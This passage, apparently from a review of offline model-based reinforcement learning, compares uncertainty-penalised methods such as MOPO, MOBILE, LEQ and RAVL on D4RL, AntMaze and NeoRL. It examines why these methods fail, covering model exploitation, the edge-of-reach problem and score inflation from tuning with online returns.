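These numbers are also noisy. Two rows for the same setting, $\kappa=0$ with three members, differ by almost 8 points on Walker2d's medium dataset. On Hopper medium-replay, the full method scores 59.3 in the ablation with seed 0, while the main results list an average of 101.6 over seeds 0 to 2. The other two seeds would have to average about 123, far above the other Hopper scores in the paper, so the two figures probably come from different runs or different ways of scoring. UNIQ's improvement over IQL may be real, but the paper's ablations do not show that ensemble disagreement causes it.

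## Benchmarks on which penalised methods collapse, and what tuning hides

MOBILE averages 80.0 on D4RL's twelve standard locomotion datasets, and CBOP, another method that penalises uncertain values in a learned model, averages about 79. Both score 0 on every AntMaze dataset.

Researchers designed most penalised methods around simulated robots that run or hop and get a reward at every step. On other tasks, or with narrower data, these methods often score below simple imitation. Their good scores usually depend on settings that researchers chose by running the trained policies in the real environment, which someone with only a dataset cannot do.

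### AntMaze

In tests by Ghasemipour and colleagues, the shared minimum that SAC-N uses failed completely on AntMaze, but MSG, which trains its critics independently, did well even in the large maze. Penalties based on critic disagreement can therefore work on AntMaze.

Methods that learn a dynamics model have a worse record. *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024) introduced LEQ and compared it with several other methods. Park and Lee ran LEQ, MOBILE and CBOP with five seeds each, using the official code for the last two, and took the other scores from earlier papers. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the two datasets for each maze. The ultra maze is the hardest and is not part of D4RL.

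| Method | Approach | umaze | medium | large | ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | model-free, lowers unfamiliar values | 79.0 | 57.5 | 15.4 | – |
| IQL | model-free, learns from recorded actions only | 74.9 | 70.6 | 43.6 | 12.0 |
| TAP | plans with a model of whole trajectories | 75.0 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| COMBO | learned dynamics, lowers simulated values | 68.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| RAMBO | learned dynamics, adversarial | 12.5 | 19.8 | 1.2 | – |
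| MOBILE | learned dynamics, uncertainty penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CBOP | learned dynamics, uncertainty penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LEQ | learned dynamics, lower expectile | 82.7 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 40.8 |

COMBO and RAMBO do without an uncertainty estimate and still do badly, so the penalty cannot be the only problem. LEQ shows that a learned dynamics model can work in the larger mazes. On D4RL's own six datasets, however, its average of 64.9 is only slightly above IQL's 63.0. (The total printed for IQL is 23.9 points lower than the sum of its scores, which makes LEQ's lead look bigger.)

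### How LEQ is cautious without a penalty

LEQ computes returns from simulated ten-step trajectories, picking one of its dynamics models at random for each step. The critic learns a lower expectile of those returns, which is an average that gives more weight to low values. The squared error has a weight of $1-\tau$ when a simulated return is below the critic's current estimate and $\tau$ when it is above, with $\tau$ less than 0.5.

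Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, and nine of ten simulated trajectories from some state reach the goal for a return of 1, while the tenth gets 0. The mean return is 0.9, but the expectile is 0.5, because the single failure counts as much as the nine successes. An expectile always lies between the lowest and highest return, so it cannot fall below 0 here, whereas subtracting a large enough penalty from the mean would give a negative value.

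LEQ also averages returns of different lengths, so it relies less on the critic's estimate one step ahead. Information about a distant reward can then travel back several steps in one update.

LEQ's caution still depends on the models, because much of the spread in returns comes from differences between their predictions. If all the models make the same optimistic mistake, all the returns are too high, and so is the expectile. Park and Lee found this in the medium mazes, where some positions are very close together but on opposite sides of a wall. Every model they trained predicted that the ant could pass through the wall, so the policy planned impossible shortcuts. Park and Lee suggest better models or a larger ensemble, but a larger ensemble would help only if some of its members predicted the wall correctly.

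### Two opposite ways to score 0

The ant walking into a wall is an example of model exploitation. An ant that stands still because every route looks too uncertain also scores 0, but the remedy is a smaller penalty.

Researchers can distinguish these failures by checking the critic's value estimates. In Nguyen and colleagues' Walker2d experiments, ensembles of 2 and 20 members both scored close to 0, but the value estimates were hugely positive with 2 members and hugely negative with 20. The small ensemble had overestimated values, and the large one had been far too pessimistic. Researchers can also vary the penalty. If a larger penalty raises the score, the original was probably too weak.

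Excessive caution is especially likely in AntMaze. If the ant is 300 steps from the goal and $\gamma=0.99$, the reward of 1 is worth $0.99^{300}=0.049$, and standing still for one step reduces this by only 0.0005. If walking carries even 0.0005 more penalty than standing still, the ant does better in the penalised problem by standing still. A penalty of that size would hardly matter for a running robot that earns a reward at every step. Park and Lee argue more generally that nearby states in these tasks have similar values, so a rough uncertainty estimate can easily change which action looks best.

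An ablation in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* supports this explanation. Adding a disagreement penalty to a method designed to work without one cut its average on four AntMaze tasks from 43.2 to between 3.2 and 12.0. Even the smallest penalty coefficient lowered it to 5.0. However, the other settings were those that worked best without a penalty, so retuning them might have recovered part of the loss.

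### What revives MOBILE

Park and Lee also changed MOBILE to find out why it fails on AntMaze. They first rewrote it with some of LEQ's implementation details, such as normalised network layers and a single critic. They then changed the relative weight of recorded and simulated transitions in the critic's training loss. MOBILE normally gives recorded transitions a weight of 5%, and LEQ gives them 75%.

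The next table shows the success rates. The last two rows come from a separate ablation in which Park and Lee replaced LEQ's lower expectile with MOBILE's penalty and kept the rest.

| Version | umaze | medium | large | ultra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBILE, official code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MOBILE, rewritten | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| with 75% weight on recorded data | 48.7 | 48.1 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 26.6 |
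| and γ = 0.997, longer simulations | 38.2 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 24.7 | 35.7 |
| LEQ with MOBILE's penalty | 62.3 | 45.5 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 42.4 |
| LEQ | 82.7 | 48.2 | 59.4 | 40.8 | 57.8 |

All versions except the last use an uncertainty penalty, and the reward is equally sparse in all of them. So neither the penalty nor the sparse reward is enough to explain a score of 0. In the two smaller mazes, most of the improvement came from giving recorded transitions more weight. A likely reason is that the recorded transitions include real arrivals at the goal and real collisions with walls, while the simulated ones may get both wrong.

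Distance accounts for most of the remaining failure in the large and ultra mazes. A reward 300 steps away keeps only 0.049 of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, but 0.41 with a factor of 0.997. Park and Lee made this change and also lengthened the simulated trajectories that generate new starting states from 5 steps to 10. Success in the two larger mazes rose from about 5% to over 25%. Neither change alone improved the overall average, which was 25.7 with only the higher discount factor and 15.7 with only the longer trajectories.

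Replacing the penalty with the lower expectile then added about 15 points, with the largest gain in the large maze. In a version of LEQ that used one-step returns, the same replacement added only about 4 points. The penalty therefore seems to lower performance on AntMaze, but the weight on recorded data matters more. Results vary between seeds, with standard deviations often above 10 points, so only the larger differences are reliable.

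### Narrow data without sparse rewards

NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL's locomotion tasks, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the data. Its datasets come from more deterministic policies of low, medium and high quality, so they cover fewer actions and states. This table shows the scores that Park and Lee list, averaged over the three quality levels.

| Robot | Cloning | CQL | EDAC | MOPO | MOBILE | LEQ |
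|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 36.5 | 52.4 | 38.6 | 6.2 | 52.1 | 74.7 |
| Walker2d | 49.9 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 23.2 | 58.2 | 61.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 49.8 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 71.8 | 54.8 |
| Average | 45.4 | 56.1 | 50.7 | 28.5 | 60.7 | 63.6 |

The MOPO scores are from the MOBILE paper's improved reproduction, which averaged 70.3 on D4RL. On NeoRL, this reproduction scores below behaviour cloning on seven of the nine datasets. On the medium-quality Hopper data, it scores 1.0 and cloning scores 51.3. EDAC also scores below cloning on that dataset, at 44.9, although it reached 101.6 on D4RL's medium Hopper data. MOBILE matches or beats cloning on all nine datasets. Narrow data can therefore be enough to make a penalised method fail, but how badly it does depends on the penalty and the rest of the algorithm.

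MOPO does worst on the two robots that can fall over, which suggests model exploitation. When Park and Lee trained LEQ on Hopper and Walker2d, it often reached a high score and then suddenly dropped to 0, mainly because the learned models sometimes predicted that the robot would keep walking when it would have fallen. MOPO may have failed in the same way, but scores alone cannot confirm it.

The pattern also appears when a policy learns from camera images. Park and Lee list scores for a simulated walker and a simulated cheetah from the image-based benchmark V-D4RL. OfflineDV2, which penalises estimated errors in the dynamics, averages 44.6 on the four random and medium-replay datasets, compared with 10.9 for cloning. On the four medium and medium-expert datasets, it averages 26.4, compared with 49.4 for cloning. Departing from the recorded behaviour can help a lot when the data are varied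 and low in quality, but copying is often better when a fairly good policy has collected narrow data.

### A penalised policy that knocks blocks over

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a penalised policy on a task that distinguishes reckless behaviour from inaction. A simulated robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stays on the bottom one. Each attempt ends in success, a failure such as a dropped block, or a timeout.

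The arm receives images from two cameras and readings of its own position. Seo and colleagues trained a latent world model, which compresses the images into vectors and predicts how these vectors change. They trained it on 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, from a policy that had learned the task online.

They then trained a new policy offline with LOMPO, the image-based method from which Lu and colleagues had taken the log-likelihood variance. Seo and colleagues replaced that penalty with the Jensen–Rényi divergence of an ensemble of five networks that predict the next vector. This divergence is the entropy of the networks' combined prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. The two terms cancel if all the networks predict the same noise, so the divergence measures disagreement. The policy's reward at each step was the learned task reward minus 0.5 times the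 divergence.

In the hard setting below, the blocks vary in size, weight and friction. Model error is the world model's average training loss along each trajectory, which measures how poorly the model fits that trajectory.

| Setting | Policy | Success | Failure | Timeout | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | policy that collected the data | 58% | 41% | 1% | 59.3 |
| Normal | LOMPO | 36% | 63% | 1% | 79.1 |
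| Normal | LOMPO with safety filter | 41% | 26% | 33% | 54.3 |
| Hard | policy that collected the data | 48% | 52% | 0% | 44.5 |
| Hard | LOMPO | 5% | 95% | 0% | 71.2 |
| Hard | LOMPO with safety filter | 41% | 36% | 23% | 32.7 |

LOMPO's penalty was necessary but too weak. LOMPO did worse than the policy that collected its data and almost never timed out, so excessive caution was not the problem. Its high model errors indicate that it often moved into situations that the world model predicts badly, despite the penalty. When Seo and colleagues removed the penalty, the policy did nothing useful, which they attribute mainly to value overestimation.

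An imitation policy trained on 200 safe trajectories worked better here too, succeeding in 52% of attempts in the normal setting and 17% in the hard one.

The safety filter in the table applies a threshold to the same measure of disagreement. Seo and colleagues calibrated the threshold on held-out trajectories and treated any simulated transition above it as a failure. They trained a fallback policy to avoid both these transitions and the failures labelled in the data. At each step, the filter replaces the arm's planned action with the fallback policy's if the planned action appears to make a failure unavoidable.

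The filter cut LOMPO's failure rate from 63% to 26% in the normal setting, but many of the avoided failures became timeouts, so the success rate rose by only 5 percentage points. In the hard setting, it rose from 5% to 41%. The disagreement estimate evidently contained useful information that the penalty had not used, though some of the benefit must come from the failure labels. The published LOMPO results cover only one penalty coefficient, so a larger one might have prevented more failures.

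Seo and colleagues also compared uncertainty measures by applying the filter to the policy that had collected the data. With the Jensen–Rényi divergence, 20% of attempts failed and 8% timed out. With the spread of the networks' mean predictions, 18% failed and 28% timed out. With MOPO's measure, the largest predicted noise, 25% failed and 11% timed out. A success rate alone would not distinguish a filter that intervenes too often from one that misses dangerous actions.

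### Settings chosen with online returns

The penalty coefficient, the number of critics and the rollout length can each determine whether a method works, and researchers have usually chosen them separately for each dataset, as with MOPO, SAC-N and EDAC. COMBO's offline selection rule is a rare exception. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* states that it tuned two settings for each dataset using returns from the true environment, and that the methods it compares against followed the same practice.

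This practice can inflate scores even when the settings make no real difference. Suppose eight settings are equally good, but their measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will then be about 14 points above their true average. The same selection effect makes a policy prefer overvalued actions. Fresh test runs would remove part of this bias, but not the part due to luck in training.

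LEQ's scores can depend greatly on the length of its simulated trajectories. Park and Lee tried 5, 10 and 15 steps on the eight AntMaze datasets and used 10 for their main results, which average 58.8. Picking the best of the three lengths for each dataset would raise the average to 65.5 without any change to the algorithm. On one of the two ultra datasets, LEQ scored 54.2 with 5 steps, 25.8 with 10 and 0 with 15.

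Many model-based methods also use the environment's true termination function, which determines when an episode ends, for example because a robot has fallen, so the learned model doesn't have to predict this. When Park and Lee made LEQ learn the termination function from data, its average on AntMaze fell from 57.7 to 29.1. On the four "diverse" datasets, it fell from 58.3 to 16.7. A termination function may be easy to write down for a simulated robot, but it would be much harder for a patient or a real vehicle.

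### Rankings under a fixed tuning budget

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, made online tuning an explicit part of the evaluation. They point out that most offline papers train a set of policies and select one by testing them online, without saying how many test episodes this took. They define a method as an algorithm together with a range for each of its settings, and the ranges stay the same for every dataset. They allow 5 to 200 critics for SAC-N, and 10 to 50 critics with $\eta$ from 0 to 1,000 for EDAC.

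The evaluation has four steps.

1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the allowed ranges and train a policy with each.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate online tuning. A bandit algorithm chooses one policy at a time, receives the return from one stored episode, and uses upper confidence bounds to choose the next policy to try.
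4. After each episode, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

Repeating the last two steps 500 times gives a curve of performance against the number of online episodes. A method that needs careful tuning starts low even if it eventually does well. Conventional papers report only roughly the far end of the curve.

Jackson and colleagues compared ten algorithms on nine datasets, three from locomotion and six from the Adroit pen, kitchen and maze tasks. No algorithm did well on all of them. ReBRAC, an actor-critic method that keeps the policy close to recorded actions, ranked first for at least one tuning budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Both use only two critics. Jackson and colleagues also tested SAC-N and EDAC but do not recommend either as a baseline for future work.

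The methods with learned dynamics did much worse. On the six datasets outside locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and never beat behaviour cloning, however many episodes the tuning used. The original papers tested all three on D4RL's locomotion tasks but not on its other tasks. The poor results may partly reflect hyperparameter ranges that suit only locomotion, but that dependence is still a serious weakness for a method that has to work without online tuning.

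More online testing sometimes made the selected policy worse. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average return than others but a higher maximum return. Jackson and colleagues call these distractor policies. After each policy had been tested for one episode, a distractor could look like the best of the eight and be selected.

They also rewrote all ten algorithms. A popular library called CORL (Clean Offline RL) already had compact implementations of the model-free ones, including SAC-N and EDAC, but they differed in incidental details, which made the algorithms harder to compare. The new code is also faster. SAC-N took 7.7 minutes to train for a million steps on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, compared with 98.8 minutes in CORL. At that speed, computing time is a weaker argument against critic ensembles, at least on HalfCheetah, where about ten critics are enough.

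Jackson and colleagues checked their implementations on 15 locomotion datasets with five seeds. The table averages the scores over the three robots.

| Dataset | Cloning | SAC-N | EDAC | MOPO | MOReL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.7 | 24.6 | 13.8 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 14.2 |
| medium | 54.0 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 66.9 | 38.5 | 83.9 |
| medium-replay | 28.7 | 80.5 | 81.3 | 55.7 | 37.5 | 72.1 |
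| medium-expert | 73.7 | 102.9 | 108.5 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 108.0 |
| expert | 103.7 | 65.3 | 28.7 | 40.1 | 24.3 | 109.0 |
| Average | 52.5 | 69.9 | 61.7 | 51.4 | 34.5 | 77.4 |

SAC-N and EDAC clearly beat cloning on everything except the expert data, where cloning beats all four penalised methods by a wide margin. MOPO and MOReL score below cloning even on the overall average. MOReL's low scores are especially surprising because the original paper reported an average of 64.4 on a similar set of datasets without the expert ones.

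Jackson and colleagues say these results match earlier implementations, but An and colleagues had reported averages above 107 for both SAC-N and EDAC on expert data. Different settings could explain the gap. In Jackson and colleagues' results, EDAC scores 4.9 on Hopper's expert data, nearly as low as in An and colleagues' test without the diversity term.

The failures outside locomotion may be due less to the learned model than to how MOPO trains its policy. Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics model and rollouts but trained the policy with ReBRAC, which penalises departures from recorded actions. This combination, MoBRAC, beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

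## 2023 and 2024: penalised methods fail when the dynamics model is perfect

MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE penalise uncertainty because a learned dynamics model makes errors that a policy can exploit. If those errors were the only problem, these methods should do at least as well with a perfect model, even if the penalty disappears. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself. On Hopper's medium dataset, the score fell from 106.6 to 17.2.

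Sims and colleagues trace the failure to short rollouts. The critic's target uses the value of a rollout's last state. If no rollout can reach that state at an earlier step, the critic never trains on it, and nothing corrects its value. They call this an edge-of-reach state. Their method, RAVL (reach-aware value learning), replaces the dynamics penalty with the minimum over an ensemble of critics. A 2023 workshop paper, *RAVL*, had already reported the failure and the method.

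### Replacing the model with the simulator

Most penalised methods use MBPO's training loop, in which SAC learns from short rollouts that start in recorded states. Sims and colleagues kept this loop but took the next states and rewards from the true simulator.

With a perfect dynamics model, every penalty is zero, whatever its coefficient. There is no disagreement because only one prediction is correct, and no predicted noise because the D4RL simulators are deterministic. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE therefore become the same unpenalised procedure, so Sims and colleagues needed only one set of runs to represent all three.

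The next table compares those runs with MOPO's and MOBILE's scores under learned models. The true-simulator scores on random data come from the February 2024 version of the paper (Sims, Lu and Teh, 2024).

| Dataset | Robot | MOPO, learned model | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | HalfCheetah | 38.5 | 39.3 | 35.2 |
| random | Hopper | 31.7 | 31.9 | 9.5 |
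| random | Walker2d | 7.4 | 17.9 | −0.4 |
| medium | HalfCheetah | 73.0 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| medium | Hopper | 62.8 | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| medium | Walker2d | 84.1 | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 72.1 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| medium-replay | Hopper | 103.5 | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| medium-replay | Walker2d | 85.6 | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 90.8 | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| medium-expert | Hopper | 81.6 | 112.6 | 6.1 |
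| medium-expert | Walker2d | 112.9 | 115.2 | 7.7 |
| Average | | 70.3 | 80.0 | 32.6 |

Sims and colleagues write in their abstract that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics, but in the body of the paper they limit the claim to "most environments". The abstract's wording fits Walker2d, where every score is below 8, and three of the four Hopper datasets, but it overstates the HalfCheetah results. Compared with MOBILE, the HalfCheetah score drops by 2.4 points on medium and rises by 0.5 on medium-replay, both less than the standard deviation of 4.1. (The paper prints the first change as a 7% fall, but its own scores give 3%.) On medium-expert, the score drops by 23 points compared with MOBILE but only 6 compared with MOPO, and the scores there have a standard deviation of 17.6.

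Replacing the learned model with the true simulator removes both the model's errors and the penalty, so the table alone cannot separate their effects. The MOPO paper includes scores for MBPO, which uses a learned model without a penalty. Yu and colleagues thought that MBPO performed "surprisingly well" offline compared with model-free methods. Averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, MBPO scored 36.9 on Hopper and 14.2 on Walker2d, while the true simulator gave 31.6 and 7.6. So on these two robots, without a penalty, a perfect model did no better than an imperfect one. This supports Sims and colleagues' argument more directly than the fall from MOBILE's scores does. On HalfCheetah, the average was 28.4 with the learned model and 76.4 with the simulator, so model errors may have mattered more there. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different code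 and different versions of the datasets.

Sims and colleagues also gradually varied the model's accuracy on Walker2d's medium-expert data. They blended the learned model's predictions with the simulator's, or with those of a random model, and retuned MOPO's $\lambda$ between 1 and 200. MOPO failed as the blended predictions approached the simulator's, while RAVL was much less sensitive to the model's accuracy.

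### Which methods the experiment covers

The claim that all penalised methods become the same procedure fits MOPO and MOBILE better than MOReL. Jackson and colleagues note that the MOReL paper claims the method does not need severely truncated rollouts. With a perfect simulator, MOReL's rollouts of hundreds of steps would come close to ordinary online learning, and there is no reason to expect that to fail.

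MOPO's penalty also disappears only because the D4RL simulators are deterministic. In the earlier example of the cart on a wet stretch of track, a perfect model would still predict a variance of 4, which MOPO would penalise.

The experiment does not cover COMBO or RAMBO. COMBO lowers values wherever simulated experience differs from the data, and would still do so with a perfect model. Sims and colleagues argue that neither method addresses the edge-of-reach problem, but the true-simulator runs do not test this claim.

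### States that a rollout reaches only on its last step

Sims and colleagues explain the mechanism with a diagram of four states, A to D, and two rollouts, one ending in C and the other in D. If, for example, rollouts last two steps, the dataset contains A and B, and the simulated trajectories are A → B → C and B → C → D, the critic learns from three different transitions.

| State whose value the critic updates | Next state whose value enters the target |
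|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C |
| C | D |

C is the last state of one rollout, but the other rollout passes through it, so the critic also trains on C. D appears only as a next state. No policy can reach D from A or B in fewer than two steps, so no rollout continues from D, however many the algorithm generates. The critic therefore never trains on D, and its value for D is whatever the network happens to output.

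Suppose every reward is 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$, but the critic values D at 10. The target for C is then 9.9, which leads to values of 9.8 at B and 9.7 at A. All three values are wrong even though the transitions are correct. In online learning, the agent would continue from D, receive no reward and lower its estimate of D's value.

The paper's Proposition 1 generalises this. It states that if the value at the last state of a $k$-step rollout has an error of $\epsilon$, the resulting error in the estimate at step $t$ is $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$. The proof shows only that the resulting error is at most this large, and the error shrinks with each step back, so the proposition does not explain why values would grow without limit.

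Growth also requires a policy that seeks out overestimated values, as it does with out-of-distribution actions. A neural network generalises between similar states, so raising C's value tends to raise D's. If D's value stays 2% above C's, each update multiplies C's value by $0.99 \times 1.02 = 1.0098$, and about 2,400 updates multiply it by ten billion.

For a deterministic model and rollouts of $k$ steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it from a dataset state in $k$ steps but no policy can reach it sooner. In a stochastic environment, almost any state may have a tiny chance of occurring early, so the definition allows a small probability density at earlier steps. When $k=1$, every state that lies one step beyond the dataset qualifies. Continuous states rarely repeat exactly, but the critic generalises between nearby states, so the danger in practice depends on how far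 the final states lie from those the critic was trained on.

A similar problem occurs in model-free learning, where a dataset of whole trajectories usually includes the next state but may lack the action the policy would take there. Simulated rollouts solve this because the current policy chooses the actions, but cutting the rollouts short creates a similar problem with states.

These results do not contradict MOPO's theorem. With a perfect model, the error estimate $u$ can be zero everywhere, and the theorem then guarantees an optimal policy. But the theorem assumes an optimiser that finds the best policy in the model, with returns over the full length of the task. SAC on rollouts of one or five steps does not meet that assumption.

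Rollout length may also partly explain why the HalfCheetah policies did not collapse. RAVL's settings use five steps on every HalfCheetah dataset but only one on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d. If the unpenalised runs used the same lengths, this cannot be the whole explanation, because RAVL uses five steps for all three robots on random data, where the unpenalised Hopper and Walker2d policies also collapsed.

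### Exploding values and ordinary rewards

The main evidence from D4RL is the size of the critic's values. When Sims and colleagues trained without a penalty in the usual learned model, the values on Walker2d's medium-expert data grew exponentially past $10^{10}$, and the policy performed poorly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value of $10^{10}$ would require a reward of about $10^8$ at every step.

The actual rewards were nowhere near that. The agent collected an average of 3.96 per step in the learned model, the same as under the true dynamics. On HalfCheetah medium, the average was 4.89 in the learned model and 5.01 under the true dynamics, and on Hopper medium-replay the averages were 2.37 and 2.44. The model was therefore not predicting enormous false rewards for the policy to exploit.

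Even an inaccurate model could not produce values of $10^{10}$ on its own. If rewards stay below 10, no trajectory has a discounted return above 1,000, however wrong the model's predictions are, so values that large must come from bootstrapping.

However, the reward comparison does not show that model errors are harmless. A model can predict normal rewards at each step while wrongly predicting that a falling robot will stay upright. Park and Lee blamed such errors for sudden collapses on Hopper and Walker2d. A policy could still exploit these errors even if the exploding values were fixed.

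### Correcting 0.4% of states

A small two-dimensional environment is the most direct test of the hypothesis because it has no learned model. An action $a$ moves the agent from position $s$ to $s' = s+a$, with a total movement of at most 1 across the two dimensions. The reward falls exponentially with distance from a fixed goal. Episodes last 30 steps, but the agent trains on 10-step rollouts that start at random positions in a 4 × 4 square. The edge-of-reach states form a thin band around the region that the agent can reach in nine steps.

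Sims and colleagues describe how a SAC agent failed in this environment.

1. For the first 25 epochs, it moved towards the goal and its return improved.
2. It then began to aim for positions and actions that it had not tried, because the critic overvalued them, and its return fell.
3. After about 160 epochs, it was reaching the edge-of-reach band. The values grew without limit, and the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point in the band.

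They then repeated the training, but replaced the critic's estimate with the true value whenever an edge-of-reach state appeared in a Bellman target. The values stayed stable and the agent learned a successful policy, although the correction affected only 0.4% of states during training. The share is probably this small partly because the correction removed the agent's incentive to visit edge-of-reach states.

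This shows that errors at edge-of-reach states caused the failure in the small environment. The true values are unknown on D4RL, so the same intervention is not practical there and the evidence is indirect.

### How RAVL uses critic disagreement

RAVL trains $N$ critics on the simulated and recorded transitions, all with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q'_j(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s').$$

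RAVL adds EDAC's diversity term and omits the dynamics penalty. An edge-of-reach state lies outside the critics' training data, so their estimates of its value should disagree and the minimum of those estimates should be low. In the two-dimensional environment, the critics disagreed much more about edge-of-reach states than about others. RAVL's values and returns there closely matched those of the runs with corrected values.

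EDAC and RAVL use the same minimum, but they penalise different state-action pairs because their critics train on different data. EDAC's critics train only on recorded actions, so their estimates tend to differ wherever the policy departs from the recorded behaviour. RAVL's critics also train on rollouts from the current policy, so their estimates can agree on an action that is missing from the log if it appears in some rollout. They differ mainly for the states at the edge.

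In the cart example, the log contains no fast approach to the dock. EDAC's critics are likely to disagree about the value of going fast, so EDAC discourages it. RAVL simulates a fast approach and trains the critics on the result. If the model is accurate, the simulated cart tips over, the critics learn a value of 0 and the policy goes slow. If the model wrongly predicts that the cart docks, the critics all learn a value of 1, so their minimum is also 1 and does not discourage going fast.

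RAVL thus lets a policy move further from the data than EDAC does, but it relies on the model being accurate there. It also needs fewer critics, perhaps because it penalises fewer pairs. It uses 10 on every D4RL locomotion dataset except Hopper medium-expert, where it uses 30. EDAC needed 50 on Hopper. RAVL still uses the shared minimum target, so Ghasemipour and colleagues' objection to such targets also applies to it.

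### RAVL with true and learned dynamics

The scores in this table are averages over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. The scores for MOBILE with the true simulator are those of the unpenalised procedure.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
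| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL keeps working when a perfect model replaces the learned one, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. Its average score barely changes, although scores on individual datasets move in both directions. The score on Walker2d medium rises from 86.3 to 101.2, while the score on Walker2d medium-expert falls from 115.5 to 103.5.

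But this robustness partly depends on tuning. Sims and colleagues kept the number of critics, the rollout length and the share of recorded data fixed when they switched to the simulator, but they retuned the diversity coefficient $\eta$ over four values. The best value changed on six of the nine datasets, rising from 1 to 200 on Walker2d medium-expert and falling from 100 to 1 on HalfCheetah medium-replay. Retuning $\lambda$ could not help the unpenalised procedure, because the penalty was zero. A longer rollout might have helped, but the comparison held rollout length fixed.

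Sims and colleagues tested sensitivity to $\eta$ on two HalfCheetah datasets with learned models. As $\eta$ varied from 1 to 100, the score ranged from 72.1 to 78.7 on medium data and from 61.7 to 74.9 on medium-replay. They call these changes minimal, but the 13-point range on medium-replay is larger than the gap between many of the methods on D4RL.

With learned models on all twelve locomotion datasets, RAVL averages 77.3, between EDAC's 76.0 and MOBILE's 80.0. MOBILE scores higher than RAVL on nine of them. RAVL's clearest gains over EDAC are on HalfCheetah, where adding simulated data raises the medium score from 65.9 to 78.7 and the medium-replay score from 61.3 to 74.9. On Hopper's medium data, RAVL scores 11 points lower than EDAC. Sims and colleagues estimate that RAVL trains about 70% faster than MOBILE overall, because it usually needs a third as many epochs and does not have to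 query several models for each penalty.

Sims and colleagues also added a minimum over five critics to OfflineDV2, the image-based method. The average score on the medium and medium-expert datasets for the simulated walker and cheetah rose from 26.4 to 31.8. On random and medium-replay data, it fell from 44.6 to 43.4. They expected this pattern, since narrower data should leave more states at the edge of reach. The results vary a lot between seeds, though. For example, OfflineDV2 scores 43.9 ± 34.4 on the walker's medium-expert data.

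### Did earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that dynamics penalties had mainly, and unintentionally, been addressing the edge-of-reach problem rather than model errors. On Hopper and Walker2d, training failed with a perfect model and no penalty but succeeded with a worse model and a penalty, which is good reason to believe that the penalties did more than compensate for a bad model.

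There is also a plausible explanation. Model uncertainty tends to rise away from the dataset, and edge-of-reach states tend to lie there too. A penalty on the steps leading to the edge can keep the policy away before the values explode. (It would have to act early, because subtracting 5 from a reward makes no difference once the critic expects ten billion.)

Sims and colleagues tested whether the penalties fall in the right places by comparing MOPO's penalty with the variance across RAVL's critics. They found positive but modest correlations.

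| Dataset | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.49 | 24% |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.43 | 18% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.27 | 7% |

Critic variance is only a proxy for being at the edge of reach, and it may rise together with MOPO's penalty simply because a state is far from the data. Lu and colleagues had found rank correlations of 0.58 on HalfCheetah and 0.73 on Hopper between MOPO's penalty and the true model error in exploited rollouts. The two papers used different measures and samples, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but there is no evidence in them that the penalty tracks critic variance better than it tracks model error. The correlations with critic variance therefore show that the penalty could have reduced edge-of-reach errors, but not that this was its main effect.

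A sharper test would take the transitions from the true simulator but compute the penalty with a learned ensemble, so that the penalty remained nonzero even though there was no model error. If the scores on Hopper and Walker2d recovered, the penalty would have to be helping for some reason other than countering model error.

Other results suggest that penalties also protect against real model errors. Without its detector, MOReL's performance often collapsed after a few hundred training steps, even though its rollouts were long enough that truncation mattered much less. In the image-based experiments, Sims and colleagues kept OfflineDV2's disagreement penalty alongside the minimum over critics because removing the penalty lowered performance.

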